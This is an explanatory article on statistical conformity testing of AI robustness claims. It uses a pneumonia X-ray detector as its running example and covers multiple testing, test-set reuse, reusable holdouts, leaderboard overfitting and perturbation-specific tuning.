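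For a given number of images, a stricter limit on false acceptance makes false rejection more likely. False acceptance harms patients, while false rejection costs the company money and may deprive hospitals of a useful device. Using more images reduces both risks, but radiologists have to label them. Schweighofer and colleagues allow a stricter limit for particularly critical requirements, which might include the one on the share of pneumonia cases that the device finds.

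### Proving that failures are rare

Some claims allow almost no mistakes in testing. Suppose the company wants to show that noise changes the device's answer on fewer than 1% of X-rays. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no changes in n independent tests would be 0.99^n. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the company needs 299 X-rays with no changed answers. To allow one changed answer, it needs 473 X-rays.

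The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the permitted failure rate. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the company would need 29,956 tests without a failure. Running that many tests is impractical if each one needs a new patient, but feasible if the claim is about noisy copies of one X-ray.

Mu and Lim's metric uses that limit and adds noisy copies of each image until the result is clear. Their formula allows for wrong verdicts on single images. If 850 of 1,000 X-rays appear to meet the limit and each verdict has an error rate of 1%, the formula puts the true share between about 83% and 86%. However, their two-page paper doesn't mention any correction for checking the result repeatedly as copies are added. Each extra check is another chance to reach a wrong verdict by luck, so the real error rate could be higher than 1%.

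### When a good average hides a weak subgroup

Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that detects scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. A system that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one scores 80% on a random sample. If the tester tests equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the system is right about at least 60% of the red parts.

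The pneumonia device could pass in a similar way. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 test images come from fixed scanners and 100 from portable ones, which hospitals often use for patients who are too ill to leave their beds:

| Scanner | Images | Correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 900 | 860 | 95.6% |
| Portable | 100 | 60 | 60.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92.0% |

The device passes overall although it misreads two out of five portable X-rays. If the tester had used 500 images of each kind, the same device would have scored about 78%. Both scores are correct. The passing score is the expected performance in a hospital where one X-ray in ten is portable, while the 78% gives both scanners equal weight. Nobody can interpret either score without knowing how the tester chose the images.

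The remedy is to test important groups separately. Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires evaluating each part of the domain against its own threshold. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend comparing robustness across the groups relevant to the claim, such as patient groups, regions or device types. If robustness differs, they recommend checking whether the way the data were collected or labelled explains it.

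Separate tests need more data, because 100 portable X-rays are enough to show that the device passes only if it gets at least 96 of them right. The company can't separately test every combination of age, sex, hospital and scanner, so it has to choose the groups that matter most. It should choose them before the test, or it may end up reporting only the groups in which the device did well.

### Testing against many perturbations

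A realistic requirement would cover blur, low contrast and patient movement as well as noise. If the company runs ten tests and allows a 5% chance of false acceptance in each, the overall chance of false acceptance can be much higher than 5%, depending on what the company does with the results.

Suppose the device must pass all ten tests. A device that is inadequate against blur has at most a 5% chance of passing the blur test by luck. It must also pass the other nine, so the chance of falsely accepting it is still at most 5%.

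False rejection becomes more likely when a device must pass all ten tests. A device with a true robust accuracy of 93% against every perturbation passes each 1,000-image test 96% of the time but, if the results are independent, passes all ten only 67% of the time. Using the same X-rays for all the tests would raise that chance, because the results would tend to rise and fall together. Doubling the number of images per test would raise it to about 99%.

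If the company may instead advertise every test that the device passes and ignore the rest, it would have a 40% chance of being able to make at least one false claim about a device just under 90% on all ten perturbations. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend controlling this overall risk, known as the family-wise error rate. They describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten would have a limit of 0.5%. They warn that it can be too strict when there are many tests.

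The extra protection is unnecessary for a device that already has to pass every test, and it would certainly be too strict. Each test would require 925 correct answers instead of 916, and the device with a true score of 93% would pass all ten only about 6% of the time. The company should therefore decide in advance whether it wants one verdict on the whole device or a list of separate claims.

Averaging the ten scores would take less work than either, but it would hide a poor score on one perturbation, just as the overall score hid the one on the portable scanner.

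### Trying again after a failure

A company can resubmit a device that fails. This is often desirable, since the company may have fixed the problem, but each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the device is just under 90% and the company's changes make no difference. With new X-rays for each attempt and a 5% limit each time, its chance of passing at least once is 23% after five attempts and 40% after ten. Choosing the best of many models by their test scores exploits luck in a similar way.

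The company can divide the 5% among all its attempts. If it plans five, it can allow 1% for each, which raises the score needed on 1,000 images from 91.6% to roughly 92.2%. If it doesn't know how many it will need, it can use half of what remains each time, so the limits are 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, but after several failures the company needs either a much better device or a much larger test to pass.

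Schweighofer and colleagues discuss the same problem for products that change after certification, and describe two procedures:

- **Fixed sequence testing:** the company tests successive versions in order, each with the full 5% limit, for as long as every version passes. The first failure ends the sequence, and no later version can pass.
- **The fallback procedure:** each version gets a share of the 5% in advance. If a version passes, its limit carries over to the next one. If it fails, that part of the budget is lost.

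Suppose the fallback procedure assigns 1% to each of five versions of the pneumonia device. If version 1 fails, version 2 still has a limit of 1%. If version 2 then passes, version 3 has a limit of 2%. Fixed sequence testing suits a product that already works and gets regular updates, whereas the fallback procedure also allows later versions to be tested after one fails.

Neither procedure helps if the company keeps some attempts secret. It could run the full test privately until the device passed and then submit only the last report. An assessor needs a record of every attempt, which the AI Act doesn't explicitly require.

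### TÜV AUSTRIA's certification scheme

*Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments* (2025) reported that, as of January 2025, the first commercial assessments of AI were only just appearing and no definitive procedure existed. TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme is one of the more detailed early attempts. The company has developed it with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019 and has used it to audit AI systems in production. Its certificate doesn't count as a conformity assessment under the AI Act, although Schweighofer and colleagues expect the approach to meet the coming standards.

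The scheme also covers software security, ethics and data protection, but its core is a performance test with three components:

1. **A defined domain.** The provider describes the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and the procedure for drawing samples. The description should be precise enough for an outsider to repeat the test.
2. **Minimum performance requirements.** The provider derives thresholds from the product's purpose and any legal duties, then refines them through a risk analysis.
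3. **A statistical test on independent samples from that domain.** The developers must not have been able to inspect these samples.

The first component is hard to define precisely. For example, "chest X-rays of adults" leaves unclear whether patients with pacemakers are included. Schweighofer and colleagues accept that no written definition can exclude every doubt, so they rely on how an "average informed user" would understand it. They compare this with product liability cases, in which courts consider what an average consumer would expect. The rule is workable, but disputes are likely to involve unusual cases, where a device may well perform badly.

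#### What the auditors found

Many of the typical mistakes from TÜV AUSTRIA's audits would undermine a robustness test:

- The test set was too small to support a confident conclusion.
- The company measured accuracy without checking how many cases the system missed or how many of its alarms were false.
- The data came only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but the company planned to sell the system throughout Europe.
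- The company simulated difficult conditions with image filters instead of collecting images taken in those conditions.
- The team saw systematic failures in unusual cases but ignored them because the validation score looked good enough.

The fourth finding applies to the pneumonia device. Its test adds noise by computer, so even passing by a wide margin wouldn't show how well the device works on images from a noisy scanner. The company should say in its claim that the noise is artificial, and add X-rays with real noise to the test if it can get them.

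#### Data leakage

Data leakage gives a model information during development that it wouldn't have in real use, or that makes its test unrealistically easy. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2017, which also involved pneumonia. The developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients, using 80% for training and 20% for validation. Many patients had X-rays in both parts, and the model memorised features of individual patients. When the developers later kept each patient's X-rays in the same part, performance was worse.

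Leakage can also come from the way a company collects or prepares its data. If it collects compressed recordings of one bird species and uncompressed recordings of another, a model can learn to recognise the file format instead of the song. Similarly, a pneumonia detector could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease if most of the sick patients came from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another. Auditors also found images from the same video in both training and test data, and found that some companies had adjusted their data using statistics from the whole collection before splitting it.

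A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because the hypothesis test allows for luck in the choice of images but not for images that the model has effectively seen before. Ten thousand leaked X-rays would give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The company should at least split its data by patient, and also by hospital if it claims that the device works in new hospitals.

#### How long a pass remains valid

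A pass holds for the domain in which the company tested the device, and that domain can change. Schweighofer and colleagues give a mathematical limit on how much the error rate can then rise. If the correct answer for any given image stays the same, the increase can't exceed the total variation distance between the old and new mix of inputs. This distance runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common.

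If the share of portable X-rays rises from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.1, so accuracy can fall by at most ten points. Here it would fall from 92% to about 88%, below the threshold. The limit is conservative, but the company can use it before anyone has labelled the new images. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest monitoring the inputs for such shifts and, when one appears, checking the device on a recent labelled sample.

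### What a robustness audit needs

An audit judges whether a test result and the other evidence support the claim. In an October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for such audits from research published since 2019. Their search of three research databases and Google Scholar returned 2,890 records. Two researchers screened these independently, and 74 studies remained after checks of relevance and quality.

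They then invited 1,720 people, whom they had found through GitHub and LinkedIn, to rate each requirement on a five-point scale. They received 143 responses in July and August 2026 and kept 128 of them:

| Requirement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Audit tools work with the system's infrastructure | 88.3% | 3.9% |
| Check the quality of the test data | 87.5% | 4.7% |
| Document risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% | 6.3% |
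| Use standardised robustness metrics | 82.8% | 10.9% |
| Address robustness through changes to training | 73.4% | 5.5% |
| Involve stakeholders according to risk | 71.9% | 8.6% |
| All 43 requirements | 81.2% | 5.9% |

The respondents also wrote 586 usable comments. Most asked for clearer wording or limits, but two identified a gap, so the team added a 44th requirement on models, data and services from other companies. The requirement on training is particularly relevant to a company that uses the same metric for tuning and testing. One respondent warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering", and in the requirement's final version, auditors assess whether a change to training has worked. An auditor who also helped choose the training method would be judging their own work.

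Several requirements would make a pass-or-fail result easier to trust. Auditors should disclose who chose and paid them, what they could not inspect, and how limited time or computing power restricted the tests. After a failure, someone should record the problem, test again once the company has dealt with it, and keep the evidence. Auditors should also trace failures through the whole system, because what looks like a fault in the model may come from the software around it.

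The survey's results are weaker evidence than they look. More than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Only 8% of the people invited replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Respondents could also easily agree that audits should check data quality, because agreeing committed them to nothing. Deloitte partly funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis. The study shows that these ideas seem sensible to people in the field, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them reach better verdicts.

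### Who should set the threshold

In TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme, the provider derives the thresholds from its own risk analysis. The provider usually knows the product best, but it also benefits from an easy test. Schweighofer and colleagues write that the limit on false acceptance should depend on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to bear. This is an odd standard for a pneumonia detector, because patients bear most of the risk.

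Owotogbe and colleagues would consult technical, legal and domain experts before the acceptance criteria are set, and would include the views of people whom a failure could harm. A radiologist could help explain what an accuracy figure means in practice. If a hospital takes 2,000 noisy X-rays a year, a robust accuracy of 90% means about 200 mistakes and 95% means about 100. The hospital can compare these figures with the number of mistakes its doctors make now and the number a second reading could catch. A notified body could then examine the reasoning behind the chosen threshold without having to set one.

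If a standard fixed the threshold, a company could not pick one that its device already meets, and hospitals could compare products more easily. Owotogbe and colleagues want similar claims to have the same measures and rules for acceptable results, where such standards exist. Their survey respondents mostly agreed, but standardised metrics drew more disagreement than any other requirement.

Numerical limits can be tied to levels of risk, so that each product doesn't need its own. Mu and Lim take their failure limits from IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, which sets stricter limits where more safety depends on the system. But those limits apply to failures in operation, and a model's failure rate on randomly altered images could be very different from its failure rate in operation.

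Fixed thresholds in a standard have the same problem as numbers in the AI Act itself, because the right test depends on the product. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore advise standards bodies not to mandate a single test, metric or threshold. They would prefer common rules on the claim, the minimum evidence and the reporting, with providers justifying every choice they make.

The statistical rules depend much less on the product than the required accuracy does. A maximum chance of false acceptance, a limit on repeated attempts and a requirement to report results for important subgroups would make sense for both X-ray devices and recruitment software. Standards bodies could set these rules and leave the required accuracy to people who know the product and its risks.

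## When the same data are used for tuning and testing

Labelled X-rays are expensive, so a company may want to use one collection both to choose its model and to test it. But when a model is chosen because it scored best out of many, part of its score is usually due to luck, and testing it again on the same images doesn't remove that part.

### How picking the best model inflates its score

Suppose the team has 50 candidate models, each with a true robust accuracy of exactly 90%. It measures them all on the same 1,000 noisy X-rays and keeps the one with the highest score. The models are equally good, but their scores will still differ, because each happens to do slightly better or worse on these particular images. The standard deviation of a score is:

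√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

If the models make their mistakes independently of one another, the highest of 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value. The top-scoring model will therefore score about 92.1%.

Suppose the company presents this score as its test result. With a 5% limit on false acceptance, a model needs 916 correct answers out of 1,000 to pass. Each candidate has a 95% chance of failing, so the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, and the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. These figures would be almost the same if all 50 models had a true accuracy just below 90% and should fail.

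| Candidates | Average best score | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 5% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 40% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 92% |
| 200 | 92.5% | Almost 100% |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates but depends heavily on the number of images. The best of 50 candidates would score about 90.7% on 10,000 X-rays and about 96% on 100 X-rays.

Choosing the candidate with the highest score is still sensible. If the candidates really differ, the winner is probably one of the better ones, even though its score is unreliable. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the same effect in terms of error: when a team picks the model with the lowest test error, that figure understates the model's true error, sometimes substantially.

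### Why real candidates show a smaller effect

Fifty checkpoints from one project tend to fail on the same difficult X-rays. If the collection contains many easy images by chance, all 50 scores rise together. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score adds further inflation only from luck that differs between checkpoints.

Two models that are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images. Suppose that for any two of the team's candidates this figure is about 96%, which means their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best of 50 would then score about 91% on average instead of 92.1%. The chance that at least one passes would fall from 92% to roughly 25%, which is still about five times the limit the test is supposed to enforce.

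*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often pairs of classifiers were both right or both wrong on the same image, using 66 models for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The average was 85%, whereas independent mistakes would have given 62%. The 20 highest-scoring models from a single automatic search on CIFAR-10 were even more alike. They had an average accuracy of 96.9% and agreed on 97.6% of images, compared with about 94% by chance.

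Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of its true value. Even without allowing for similarity between models, they could test 257,397, provided that they fixed the models in advance. Allowing for similarity made the number about four times as large.

A medical test set gives much less protection. If it has 1,000 X-rays and a model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is about one percentage point. Even a single model's score will therefore be off by more than one point about three times in ten.

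### Why new images restore the 5%

The winning model was lucky on a particular set of X-rays, and that luck doesn't carry over to others. If the company draws 1,000 new X-rays and tests only the winner, a model with a true accuracy of just under 90% again has a 5% chance of passing, whether the team chose it from 50 candidates or 50,000.

This works only if the company commits to one model before anyone sees the new results. If it tests its five best models on the new X-rays and submits the one that scores highest, the selection effect returns, and the chance of false acceptance can rise to 23%. Adding new noise to the old X-rays doesn't help much, because a model's luck depends largely on which patients are in the collection.

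### When each result shapes the next model

In the calculation so far, all 50 models existed before the team measured any of them. In practice, a team measures a model, changes something because of the result and measures again. Researchers call this adaptive reuse, which *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts with designing all the models first and then testing them in one go.

Mania and colleagues explain that, for k models fixed in advance and n test images, the largest error in any score is on the order of √(log k ÷ n). If the analyst instead chooses each model after seeing earlier scores, the largest error can reach the order of √(k ÷ n), which grows much faster with k.

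Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that comes close to this limit without any knowledge of the subject. Applied to a test of 1,000 X-rays, half of which show pneumonia, it would work like this:

1. Submit 200 lists of random answers and note the score of each.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%, which will be about half of them.
3. For each X-ray, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

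Each kept list matches the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final list would score about 60%, compared with about 54% for the best single random list. The same procedure would do no better than tossing a coin on any other X-rays.

No honest company would do this deliberately, but an analysis that looks normal can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) created 20,000 artificial records with 10,000 attributes each. The attributes and the label that the classifier had to predict were all random. They used half of the records for training and held back the other half, called a holdout.

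Their simulated analyst looked for attributes correlated with the label in the training data, and kept only those with a similar correlation in the holdout. The analyst then combined 500 of them into a classifier and measured its accuracy on the same holdout. The result was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new records. The measured accuracy was too high because the analyst had also used the holdout to choose the attributes, even though that check looked like good practice.

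A team that reuses its test X-rays can learn more from them than a single score. It can look at the images the model got wrong, collect similar ones for training, and test the next version on the original X-rays.

### Thresholdout, a reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets analysts consult a holdout many times without learning enough to fit a model to it. A computer keeps the holdout and answers questions such as "What share of noisy X-rays does this model classify correctly?" Its operator sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For each question, the algorithm does the following:

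1. Calculate the model's score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. Compare the gap between the two scores with the threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout score with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is four points. If a model scores 93% on the training X-rays and 91% on the holdout, the algorithm returns 93%, so the team learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If a model scores 97% on the training X-rays and 88% on the holdout, the algorithm might return 88.4%, which uses one unit of the budget. The algorithm never releases an exact holdout score.

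With high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the true value until the budget runs out, however the team picks its questions. The proof of this guarantee uses differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person in it. Here, the noise prevents any single X-ray from affecting the answers much, which limits what the team can learn about the particular images in the holdout.

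The algorithm gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy when the artificial records were purely random. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst using it still found a good classifier.

Using it for the pneumonia device would be harder. Models often do much better on their training images than on new ones, especially after adversarial training, so almost every question could use up some of the budget. The company could avoid this by supplying its validation score instead of the training score, since the proof holds wherever the first estimate comes from.

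The bigger obstacle is the amount of data required. Suppose the team wants to ask 50 questions with a budget of five, and to be 95% sure that every answer is within three points of the truth. Using the constants in the published proof, it would need a holdout of about 70 million X-rays. These constants are very conservative, and the experiment by Dwork and colleagues succeeded with a holdout of 10,000 records because they used looser settings than the proof requires. A company that did the same would be taking a sensible precaution, but it would not have a mathematical guarantee.

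### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions on websites such as Kaggle. Competitors see the test inputs but not the correct labels. They submit answers repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score.

The Ladder publishes a new score only if it is a clear improvement:

1. Calculate the new model's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If the error rate is lower than the best published one by more than a fixed step, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
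3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

With a step of one percentage point, five versions of the pneumonia model might produce these results:

| Version | Actual score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 86% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 86% |
| 3 | 87.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 87.1% | 88% |
| 5 | 89.3% | 89% |

The team doesn't find out that version 2 was slightly better than version 1, or how version 4 compared with version 3. An attack with random answers depends on such small differences. When Blum and Hardt ran this attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the scores on an ordinary leaderboard that reported them almost exactly became badly inflated, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from chance.

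The guarantee covers only the best model so far. The gap between the published figure and that model's true error rate is at most on the order of (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3), even if the competitor bases every submission on earlier results. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step automatically, based on how much the new model's errors differ from the old one's. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the ranking hardly changed.

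Competitors can weaken the Ladder's protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A device maker could have the same effect by submitting related models through several subsidiaries.

The mathematical guarantee is also weak for small test sets. For 50 submissions, 1,000 X-rays and a one-point step, the formula allows an error of more than 70 points. The actual error would almost certainly be far smaller, but an assessor couldn't cite the theorem as evidence of that.

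### Releasing only "pass" or "fail"

A conformity test can release even less information than the Ladder. Dwork and colleagues analyse a method called SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no, and a practical rule for repeated tests follows from their analysis.

Suppose an assessor keeps 1,000 X-rays secret and allows five attempts, limiting the chance of false acceptance to 1% in each. The assessor replies only "pass" or "fail", and the process ends with the first pass. A company making its third attempt must have heard "fail" twice, because a pass would have ended the process. It has therefore learned nothing from the replies that could help it fit its third model to these X-rays. The overall chance of false acceptance is at most 5%, the sum of the five limits, even though the assessor uses the same images every time.

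If the assessor also reveals the number of correct answers, the argument no longer works. Each attempt then has 1,001 possible results, so by the third attempt there are about a million possible pairs of earlier results, and the company could submit a different model in response to each pair.

The rule has drawbacks. Each attempt has a stricter limit than a single test would, and a result of "fail" doesn't help the company find the fault, so it has to look for it using its own validation data. The assessor must also keep everything else about the test secret, including which images the device got wrong, and this may be difficult if a hospital or regulator wants an explanation.

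### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Several large studies found much less inflation in published benchmark scores than the worst-case theory suggests. Under that theory, many scores should be badly inflated, because researchers have reused some benchmarks for a decade.

#### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for both benchmarks by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 from the same source as the originals. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels as the original team had done. They then tested a wide range of published models:

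| Benchmark and model | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new images, but reuse of the old test images was probably not the main reason. Later models came from more years of tuning on the old images, so if much of their progress had been overfitting, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed and the advantage grew. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images.

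Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest of their candidate images for ImageNet, the models scored almost as high as they had originally.

This is only partly reassuring for a company facing a pass-or-fail test. The best ImageNet model would have passed an 80% threshold on the old images and failed it on the new ones, even though it was still among the best models.

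#### Kaggle competitions

The rebuilt benchmarks couldn't completely separate the effect of overfitting from that of a change in the images. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison using Kaggle's records. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used only for the final ranking. If competitors overfit to the public part, their scores on the private part should be lower.

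Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no sign of overfitting in most of them. The highest-scoring submissions sometimes showed a small effect, typically under one percentage point of accuracy. The researchers question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable, since differences between the public and private data caused larger problems.

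The result surprised many specialists, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also describes it as surprising. One explanation, which Blum and Hardt had already suggested, is that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are unknowingly using something like the Ladder.

#### Tuning on the test set on purpose

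Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the selection effect directly. They trained 36,000 models on five datasets. In each run, they trained one type of model with 30 random hyperparameter settings, then chose one setting by its score on validation data and another by its score on the test data. The difference between the two test scores is the inflation:

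| Dataset | Examples available | Average inflation | Largest for any model type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 9,594 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| MRPC (sentences with the same meaning) | 4,076 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 2,767 | 1.8 points | 2.8 points |

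When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model type on the test data, the best model type stayed the same on all five datasets, and only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places. They conclude that comparisons between models can still hold if everyone tunes on the test data, although they don't recommend doing so.

They also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, and the small advantage from tuning on the test data disappeared.

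*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies a related problem, in which further tuning improves the validation score but yields a model that does worse on new data than one already tried. About 60% of the study's tuning runs showed no such effect.

### Why a small medical test may be different

Most of this evidence concerns rankings, whereas a conformity test compares one model with a fixed threshold. Raising every model's score equally doesn't change their ranking, but it can let a model pass that would otherwise have failed. If reuse adds one percentage point to the score of a device whose true accuracy is just under 90%, its chance of passing on 1,000 images rises from 5% to about 27%.

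The number of examples also matters. In the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, the inflation was largest where there were fewest examples. Several of the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues investigated had very small test sets. One competition had 400 public examples and 100 private ones, and another had 209 of each. Medical test sets can easily be this small, especially for a rare disease or one subgroup of patients, and so can industrial ones if a factory produces only a few dozen defective parts a year.

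In another outlier, competitors had to interpret recordings of brain activity. The test data came from only seven people, and the organisers hadn't split the recordings at random, which competitors could exploit. Medical datasets often have many images from few patients or hospitals, so the number of independent examples may be much lower than the number of files.

The number of classes may also matter. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* and Mania and colleagues both cite theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes. The pneumonia device has two classes, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet.

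Finally, Kaggle competitors know that hidden data will decide the final ranking, so they gain little from overfitting to the public scores. A company that assesses its own product faces no such test, at least until hospitals start using the device. It may also see every image and every mistake, whereas competitors see only a score. Fregonara and colleagues chose settings at random, so no result influenced the next choice. They expect that manual tuning or more advanced search methods could produce more inflation.

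None of these studies tested small medical datasets under realistic commercial conditions. The inflation there could be modest, because a company's candidate models are usually very similar. But the company would have to show this for its own data. The obvious way is to test the chosen model on new X-rays, which would make the old result unnecessary.

### Keeping test data independent

The US FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection devices for radiology, issued in 2012 and updated in September 2022, includes, in its recommendations for testing the software on its own, a separate section on reusing test data. Medtech Insight's *US FDA explains clinical study, pre-market requirements for computer-assisted detection devices* lists test data reuse among the points the agency clarified after consulting on a draft.

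The guidance doesn't bind companies, and it covers only software that marks suspicious parts of an image, such as possible lung nodules. It excludes software that estimates how likely a disease is or decides which patients a doctor should see first. The pneumonia device flags whole X-rays, so it might well fall outside the guidance.

#### Who holds the data

The safest arrangement is for the assessor to hold the test X-rays and run the device on them, so that the company can't inspect the images or run extra tests in private. A notified body may do this under the AI Act, but it would need its own labelled X-rays for every type of product it assesses.

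Under internal control there is no outside assessor, but the company can still separate tuning from testing. A small group could hold the test images, run the final model and report the result, without giving the developers access to the images or the list of errors. This is weaker than an outside test because both groups work for the same managers, who want the product to pass.

#### How much to release

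Kaggle limits how often competitors may submit and, to some extent, how precise the published scores are. A conformity test could do the same, but the number of evaluations is a poor measure of the risk, because five evaluations that show the developers every misread X-ray reveal far more than fifty that return only "pass" or "fail". A useful limit therefore has to cover both the number of evaluations and what the developers learn from each.

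#### What to record

A log should record every evaluation on the test data, including failed and abandoned ones, with the date, the model version, the metric and perturbation settings, and exactly what the developers learned. The computer that holds the images can create these entries automatically, which is more reliable than asking the team to remember.

An assessor can then choose the right correction. If the company measured ten finished models in a single round and submitted the best, dividing the 5% limit by ten is enough. If the log shows that the developers saw each score and changed the model in response, no simple correction is available, and the assessor should ask for new X-rays.

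#### When to replace the data

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets when running a series of benchmark challenges. After each round, the organisers turn that round's test set into validation data. A device maker could do the same with each new version. If the first version fails, the developers can study all 1,000 labelled X-rays to find out why, use them to improve the tuning, and test the next version on 1,000 that nobody has used.

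New images should come from the same domain as the old ones, but Recht and colleagues found that it is hard to recreate a dataset later. A simpler approach they describe is to collect a larger dataset at the start, divide it at random and keep one part hidden for years. For X-rays, the company should again make that division by patient.

But hidden data can become outdated, and the draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks recommends that re-evaluations use data that represent the domain at that time. A company could keep enough X-rays hidden for the first few attempts and add a recent sample each year. It should report results on the old and new images separately, because a lower score on the new ones could come from overfitting or from a change in the patients or scanners.

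## When the model is tuned to the perturbations in the test

New X-rays remove the advantage a model gets from lucky selection on the old ones, but they don't help if the company adds the same noise it used in tuning. The pneumonia detector would still pass even if it had learned to cope with that noise and very little else.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed how narrow this kind of learning can be. They trained copies of one network on photographs in 16 everyday categories, using different distortions for different copies. Uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white. Both look like grain to a person, but a network trained on either kind performed close to chance when tested on the other.

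Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Two networks each trained on eight distortions and did well on all of them, but on a kind of noise missing from their training, they got only 11% to 14% of the photographs right. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network that had trained on the missing noise got more than 70%.

The company's test uses uniform noise, but a scanner with faulty pixels produces something closer to salt-and-pepper noise. The networks in this experiment date from 2018 and were trained on a fairly small set of photographs. A modern detector might do better on unfamiliar noise, but testing on uniform noise again won't show whether it does.

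### ImageNet-C and its reserved corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of robustness to natural changes in images. It applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The types fall into four categories: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. The tester divides the model's errors on each type by those of AlexNet, an early network, and averages the 15 ratios as a percentage. A score of 100 means the model does as badly as AlexNet. ResNet-50, a common network, scored 76.7.

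Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruption types in their test and ask anyone who does so to disclose it, because this training would make a model look more robust than it is. They also supply four extra corruptions, one per category, for use during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (mud or rain on the lens) and altered colour saturation. A team can use these four to choose a checkpoint and then test it on the other 15. This keeps the validation and test perturbations separate, as is usual for the images.

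*BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one model to another, uses the lists the other way round. It trains the first model on the main corruption types and tests the second on the four extra ones. Either way, separating the lists is useful only if they are different enough. Speckle noise and Gaussian noise have different names and formulas, but a model that can handle one may need to learn very little to handle the other.

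### Do the gains carry over to different corruptions?

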